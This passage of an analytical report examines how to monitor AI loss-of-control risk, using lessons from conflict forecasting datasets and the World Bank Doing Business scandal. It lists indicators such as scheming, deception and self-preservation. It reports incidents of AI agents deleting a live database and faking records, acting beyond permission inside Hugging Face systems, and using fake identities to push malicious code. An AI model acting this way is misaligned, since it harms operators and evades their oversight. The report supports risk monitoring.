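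An earlier version showed why the start of a conflict is hard to predict. It overestimated the risk that existing conflicts, such as Sudan's, would continue, and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that on average they matched how often conflict occurred. But always forecasting the historical average would also be well calibrated, without separating dangerous cases from safe ones. The earlier version did not do this well either, because few of its probabilities were above 75% or below 5%.

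The 2020 version combined 16 country-level models. Some used structural data, including V-Dem's ratings of political institutions, which the researchers expected to matter most a couple of years ahead. Others used data on recent protests, coups, elections and droughts to pick up early signs of tension. One model, trained only on conflict onsets, predicted conflict poorly by itself but helped the combined system anticipate new conflicts. The system now forecasts the number of deaths rather than only the chance of crossing a threshold, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*.

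The same division could work for AI. The number of agents with access to important systems might indicate which companies are most exposed, while a run of near misses might indicate when trouble is close. Nobody has shown that either predicts serious harm.

### Indications and warning

Indications and warning is an intelligence method in which analysts watch for signs listed in advance, without using a statistical model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues trace the American practice to the early Cold War, when analysts looked for troop deployments and preparations for missile launches. The method suits military threats because an army can't invade without moving soldiers, fuel and ammunition. If none of these has moved, an attack is probably not imminent.

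False alarms are common because many of these signs also have harmless causes. From 1981, the KGB's Operation RYaN had officers look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lit windows in government buildings at night and increased demand for blood donors. According to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, Moscow asked for alarming signs, so officers reported them without believing them. The programme may also have been designed around a past crisis, since Soviet leaders remembered being caught unprepared by the German invasion of 1941.

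False alarms can also make analysts dismiss a real one. In spring 1973, Israel raised its military readiness at considerable cost for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. Egypt massed troops again before attacking that October. The indicators picked up the buildup, but Israeli military intelligence largely explained it away as an exercise. Its analysts wrongly thought Egypt would not fight until it had better long-range air power, a belief shaped by Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in 1967.

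### Seven indicators and six levels

For loss of control over AI, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST propose these indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
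- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, money or help beyond what operators allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing alignment after deployment.

They then define six levels, shortened here:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
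| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

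The indicators overlap. An agent that hides a mistake to avoid being replaced could count under scheming, deception and self-preserving behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply these three labels to the Replit agent that deleted a live database and then created over 4,000 fake user records. Because levels 3 and 4 depend partly on how many indicators occur together, one act can look like several dangers converging.

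Some indicators are also too broad to give warning. The report lists insecure AI-written code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of such files. Ordinary programming errors could produce that result, so this indicator may be present all the time, in which case it can't show whether risk has risen from one month to the next.

### The Level 2 assessment

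In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents. In the first, OpenAI models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IST identified unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation as indicators in this case. The second set was Anthropic's three cases of unauthorised access. The third came from the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent in a cybersecurity test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Here IST identified resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

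Under the published criteria, the same facts could support several levels. All the incidents began in evaluations, which suggests Level 1, but the agents reached real systems, which suggests at least Level 2. A case with two indicators meets a criterion for Level 3, and a case with three meets one for Level 4. If deception and manipulation were a single indicator, the British case would have two indicators instead of three. The criteria are separated by semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case has to meet one or several.

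In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the report's authors explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the British case is below Level 4. The choice between Levels 2 and 3 is still unsettled, because the schema doesn't specify how many incidents count as a pattern rather than as "isolated". In September, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) described many more incidents involving OpenAI agents, including an attack on a software repository. These strengthen the case for Level 3, although several came from the same company's evaluations.

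Level 2 is defensible, since the known cases were few and people contained them. However, another group could apply the same rules and reach a different level. IST could give several teams the same incident files and publish how often they agree.

The level may also be unable to fall. The schema has no time window, so an incident from 2025 could count forever. Taken literally, the schema already rules out Level 0 because researchers have documented indications. The UK's terrorism threat level, which IST used as a model, can fall, and it dropped from "severe" to "substantial" in February 2022. IST could count only incidents from the past 12 months and lower the level once they have stayed below its threshold for a full year. It would also need to adjust for how widely AI agents are used, or their spread could make incidents "widespread" even if each agent became safer.

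A lower level would be reassuring only if people could detect the signs. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

### Testing without a catastrophe

The Task Force had 117 onsets to learn from, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can calculate how often an AI indicator would have given warning of one. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without one would have a probability of about 90% if the annual chance were 1%, and about 60% if it were 5%.

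Researchers can instead test whether an indicator predicts lesser outcomes. One such outcome could be the "control incident" described in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of severity. Deviation causes limited harm, bounded loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, and strict loss of control is the worst.

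A study could test whether a company's near misses in one quarter predict its control incidents in the next better than a forecast that the number of incidents will stay the same. Ten companies over three years would provide about 120 company-quarters, whereas a single worldwide score, such as a risk clock, would provide 12 quarters. The predictor and the outcome should come from separate sources. Otherwise, a company that improves its detection will report more of both, and the indicator will seem to work.

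Success would show that the indicator gives warning of control incidents, but not of a catastrophe. Conflict research offers some encouragement. ViEWS includes models trained on months with at least one death to help predict months with at least 25, and the Task Force's model worked for both civil wars and democratic collapse. But those researchers could check their models against examples of the larger or different outcome. Small AI incidents may come mostly from clumsy mistakes, while a catastrophe might come from a system careful enough to avoid small incidents.

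When there is too little data to build a model of an event, a monitor could ask forecasters a dated question, such as "Will any AI developer confirm before 1 July 2027 that its agent gained unauthorised access to at least three outside organisations?" The forecasters would give probabilities, and the monitor would publish their Brier scores beside those of a baseline. According to slides from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consultancy, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in political forecasting) are about as accurate as the Task Force's models.

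Such questions could also test the indicator itself. If a random half of the forecasters saw the monitor's latest readings and made better predictions than the rest, the readings would contain useful information that the others lacked. If the two halves did equally well, the readings might add nothing to what forecasters already knew from the news. But good forecasts about events with a 20% chance would not show that the same people can tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk. A warning can also prevent the incident it predicts, for example by prompting a company to repair its test environment. It will then count as a false alarm unless the monitor has recorded the repair.

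Blind coding of past periods tests whether an upward trend comes from the coders' expectations or changing standards. Coders receive reports from, say, 2024 and 2026 in random order, without dates or the names of companies and models, and score them using a fixed codebook. If the trend disappears, one of these probably caused it. If the trend remains, those explanations become less likely, but the reports may still overrepresent 2026 because journalists were paying more attention. Coders, human or machine, may also recognise famous cases.

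Researchers could adapt the method to test for warning by giving coders only what was public on 30 June 2026, before the summer's disclosures, and asking them for a risk level. The Loss of Control Observatory's count would have given them little help. It was only about half as high in June as in the month to mid-March, although some of the most serious incidents were about to become public. One case isn't enough to tell whether the count gives warning, especially since it tracks users' complaints and these incidents occurred in company tests. Coders would also need a codebook written before July, because anyone writing one now can include exactly the signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

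## Revisions, pressure and gaming

To check whether a count could have served as a warning in June, an analyst needs the figures as they stood in June. Most databases later revise their figures because late reports arrive, editors correct codes, and new sources or rules change which events are counted. These revisions usually improve the data, but they can also create false trends. A publisher could also change old scores for bad reasons.

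### Why recent months look calm

On 30 June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events in Africa for the week beginning 17 June. By December it listed 870 for the same week. To measure such delays for *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues downloaded the data every Sunday for 11 months. They needed their own copies because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever someone edits an entry, so the current dataset doesn't show when an event first appeared.

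The newest weeks in such a dataset nearly always look too quiet. Suppose an AI monitor publishes this chart on 30 April:

| Month | Incidents recorded by 30 April | Share usually recorded by this stage | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| February | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| March | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| April | 60 | 50% | 120 |

The recorded count falls by 40% between January and April, although incidents have probably risen by a fifth. The correction divides each count by the share that has usually arrived by that stage:

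estimated final count = count so far / usual share recorded so far.

The share of a month's incidents recorded by a given date can be estimated from earlier versions of the chart. If the 31 January version showed 50 incidents for January and the current one shows 100, half had been recorded by the end of the month. Averaging over many months gives a steadier figure. Statisticians call this kind of correction for late reports nowcasting, and epidemiologists used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. It estimates how many incidents the monitor will eventually record, which may still be far fewer than actually occur.

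The estimate for the latest month is also the least certain. If the share recorded by the end of a month has varied between 40% and 60%, April's final count could be from 100 to 150. The monitor could publish that range, or leave the month off the chart until more reports arrive.

A single correction for reporting delays may not suit every kind of event or every country. Razakason and colleagues found that protests and events with more deaths entered ACLED quickly. In Sudan, most reporting happened in the first five weeks, but in Cameroon an event that was still missing was most likely to appear around week 13. A correction averaged across the two countries would be too large for Sudan's recent weeks and too small for Cameroon's.

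If severe incidents are reported faster than minor ones, recent months will also look too severe. Suppose every month has 20 severe and 80 minor incidents, and the monitor records 90% of the severe ones and 40% of the minor ones by the end of the month. The first chart will show 18 severe and 32 minor incidents, so the severe share will be 36% instead of 20%. That share will fall as more reports of minor incidents come in.

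### Datasets that keep changing

ACLED calls its data a "living dataset". It merges duplicates, deletes events that turn out not to qualify, and overwrites an entry when a death toll rises or a group claims an attack. An analyst who downloads only each week's new events will miss these changes.

These revisions can go back to any date, according to ACLED (2023). Before adding a new source to its regular coverage, ACLED also codes a few years of that source's older reports, so that the count doesn't jump on the day the source is added. This can shift the jump to an earlier date. In September 2024, for example, ACLED added a partner organisation's data on Côte d'Ivoire going back to January 2021 (*Update Log*), so any increase due to the new partner would appear in 2021.

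UCDP's preliminary monthly dataset flags doubtful events with labels such as "Check Deaths" and "Check Dyad" (used when it is unclear which two parties were fighting). The monthly data also include conflicts too small for the annual dataset (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*). An event that runs from January into February appears in both months' releases, so an analyst who joins the files without removing duplicates will count it twice. Each release has a version number, such as 26.0.4 for April 2026, and Högbladh (2025), in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, tells users to always include it in their analyses.

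V-Dem revises its scores the most extensively. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, which changes scores in earlier reports. Experts join, leave and revise old ratings, and because the model estimates all experts and countries together, new ratings for one country can slightly shift the scores of others. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore warns users not to compare scores from different versions of the dataset.

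Suppose last year's version gave a country 0.52 for 2024, and this year's gives it 0.50 for 2024 and 0.49 for 2025. Someone who compares the latest score in each version will see a fall of 0.03, but the country's score fell by only 0.01 between the two years, and the other 0.02 comes from recalculating the 2024 score. Comparing headline findings can lead to the same mistake. An earlier V-Dem report said that democracy for the average citizen was back to its 1986 level, and Nord and colleagues say it is back to 1978. An analyst would have to compare the two versions' scores for the same years to find out how much of that difference is new decline.

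This is only possible if old vintages remain available. Fair tests of forecasts also need them, and they help guard against mistakes. V-Dem's *Cautionary notes* describes an error in version 14 that visibly distorted a few series, including one for Uruguay, and advises researchers to check affected results against version 13.

### AIM's change of method

A change in the rules can cause a larger break than late reports do. Until November 2024, AIM used a classifier that its news supplier, Event Registry, had trained to recognise sentences describing AI incidents. OECD's *Event Registry data* defined an incident as an "unexpected or unintended event" that caused harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". A chatbot that gave useless answers could therefore count even if nobody was harmed, while a deliberate deepfake fraud fitted poorly. The current definitions require actual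 or plausible harm and cover harm from deliberate use.

The old classifier had 89% precision and 90% recall in tests, but its F1 score for the type of harm was only 0.57, so charts of particular harms before the change are not very reliable. The OECD gives no comparable figures for the language models that replaced this classifier.

The OECD has been relabelling the older entries with the new method. This should make the definitions consistent, but it can't recover incidents the old classifier rejected. Suppose the new system also has a recall of 90%, and the two systems' misses are independent. Incidents from before the change have to pass both systems, so AIM would contain 81% of them, compared with 90% of later ones. The count would rise by 11% at the changeover even if nothing else changed. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new system on all the old AI news, including the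 events AIM left out.

Another remedy is to code the same period with both the old and new methods, as V-Dem does when its historical experts also rate the early 20th century. If the old method yields 300 incidents from three months of news and the new one yields 360, an analyst can multiply the older counts by 1.2 to join the two series.

That assumes the ratio was always 1.2. It may not have been, because the old definition probably missed more deepfake fraud, which was less common in 2020 than in 2024. The monitor should calculate separate ratios for the main types of harm and check them by coding a sample of news from 2020 or 2021 under both definitions. If the ratios differ widely between periods, publishing two series with a gap between them is more honest.

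### How scores changed at the World Bank

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2021 the Bank released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale into changes to the 2018 and 2020 editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes in unusual detail how pressure on a score can work.

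In October 2017, the team approved a final report in which China fell from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data were added to China's. That would have put China 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons. Another idea was to use only the better of the two cities in China's data, Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have raised other countries too.

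The team's leaders then looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question". They changed three, which covered starting a business, borrowers' and lenders' legal rights, and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point, returning it to 78th. One of them gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts had disagreed about the law's effect, so the new score was defensible, and no other country had the same law.

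In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries. After staff confirmed that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it first instead. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points, partly because Simeon Djankov, a senior official, doubted its reforms and had three left out even though the team had confirmed them.

The investigators concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had pressed for the changes to China's data. Georgieva told Devex that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, and Djankov denied having revised the 2018 report. The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Kim suggested that staff might have mistaken his interest in China's ranking for an instruction to improve it, which would mean that a powerful person can distort a score just by asking about it.

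According to the business magazine CFO, Bank staff reported irregularities in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the China edition appeared. Many had feared retaliation and raised their concerns with management only after Djankov had left. An internal review confirmed the altered data, and WilmerHale then searched 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the findings.

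The Bank also had a financial interest in showing that its clients' scores rose, because it sold advice to governments, some of it on how to improve their *Doing Business* results. Even honest advice can weaken an indicator. For example, the data for China came only from Beijing and Shanghai, so China could improve its score by reforming rules only in those two cities.

### Who pays for the monitor

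None of the evidence about AI monitors suggests anything like this, but some monitors have similar conflicts of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute funds the Loss of Control Observatory, and an agent in one of the institute's tests caused an incident that IST used in its Level 2 assessment. If the Observatory extended its work to incidents in tests, it would have to score its funder. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI and also grades AI companies, so good grades might weaken its case. A monitor funded by AI companies would instead have a reason to grade them leniently.

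A funder can also end a series without changing any scores. FEWS NET, a famine warning system that the US government pays for, went offline in January 2025 after the government froze foreign aid, and resumed later that year. ICEWS, a conflict dataset that began with DARPA money, stopped releasing new events in 2023. Its successor, POLECAT, uses a different list of event types, so researchers can't simply add the new data to the old. An AI monitor with one funder could have a similar gap while incidents were rising. Having several funders would reduce that risk, as would an agreement to archive the data, code and instructions somewhere the funder doesn't control.

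### The cost of looking for incidents

Companies also respond to being scored. Suppose a monitor deducts one point for each incident a company discloses. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident only 20% of the time, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed five points before disclosing it loses the company fewer points on average. A monitor could therefore penalise concealed incidents much more heavily than disclosed ones.

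This doesn't help with incidents that a company never looked for, because a company can't conceal what it doesn't know. A laboratory that searches millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, risks bad publicity that a competitor that searches less avoids. If disclosures start to affect sales or regulation, companies may cut back their searches, and the published count could fall while the number of incidents rises. A monitor can reduce this incentive by giving credit for the search itself, based on how many records the company examined and how many planted test cases it found. Legal reporting duties, like those for automated vehicle crashes in the US, also help, though companies may interpret the rules narrowly.

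### Safeguards used elsewhere

Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and access to the underlying data for researchers. They also suggested keeping rankings within the team until the report was final. These measures would have caught different parts of the *Doing Business* affair.

Rules fixed before coding would have stopped one change. Djankov brought forward a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said the Bank never announced a new method and applied it in the same year, but nobody could produce a written rule. Fixed rules would have helped less in China's case, because coders would have had to make a judgement about the disputed law under any codebook.

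A dated log would have shown three Chinese scores rising after the team had approved the report. Publishing the final data might not have exposed these changes, since each altered value looked plausible. ACLED's log of changes and its *Deleted endpoint* (2025), which lists the events ACLED has removed, give outsiders part of such a record. An AI monitor could go further by recording the old value, new value, reason and person responsible for every change, including changes made before publication.

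V-Dem's published expert ratings let outsiders check whether a score moved because experts changed their minds or because the model changed. Coppedge and colleagues report that in over ten years they have removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of more than 5,000 experts, and that they keep the originals in an archive.

V-Dem also excludes people with close ties to parties or senior officials, and keeps its experts' names secret, partly because governments have reason to influence them. Secrecy protects the experts from pressure but prevents readers from checking them for conflicts of interest. FLI names its reviewers, which allows that check but leaves them more exposed to pressure. An outside auditor who can see the names but may not publish them would provide some protection against both problems. The auditor should also be able to see the monitor's correspondence with its funders, since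 the decisive evidence at the World Bank came from emails and interviews.
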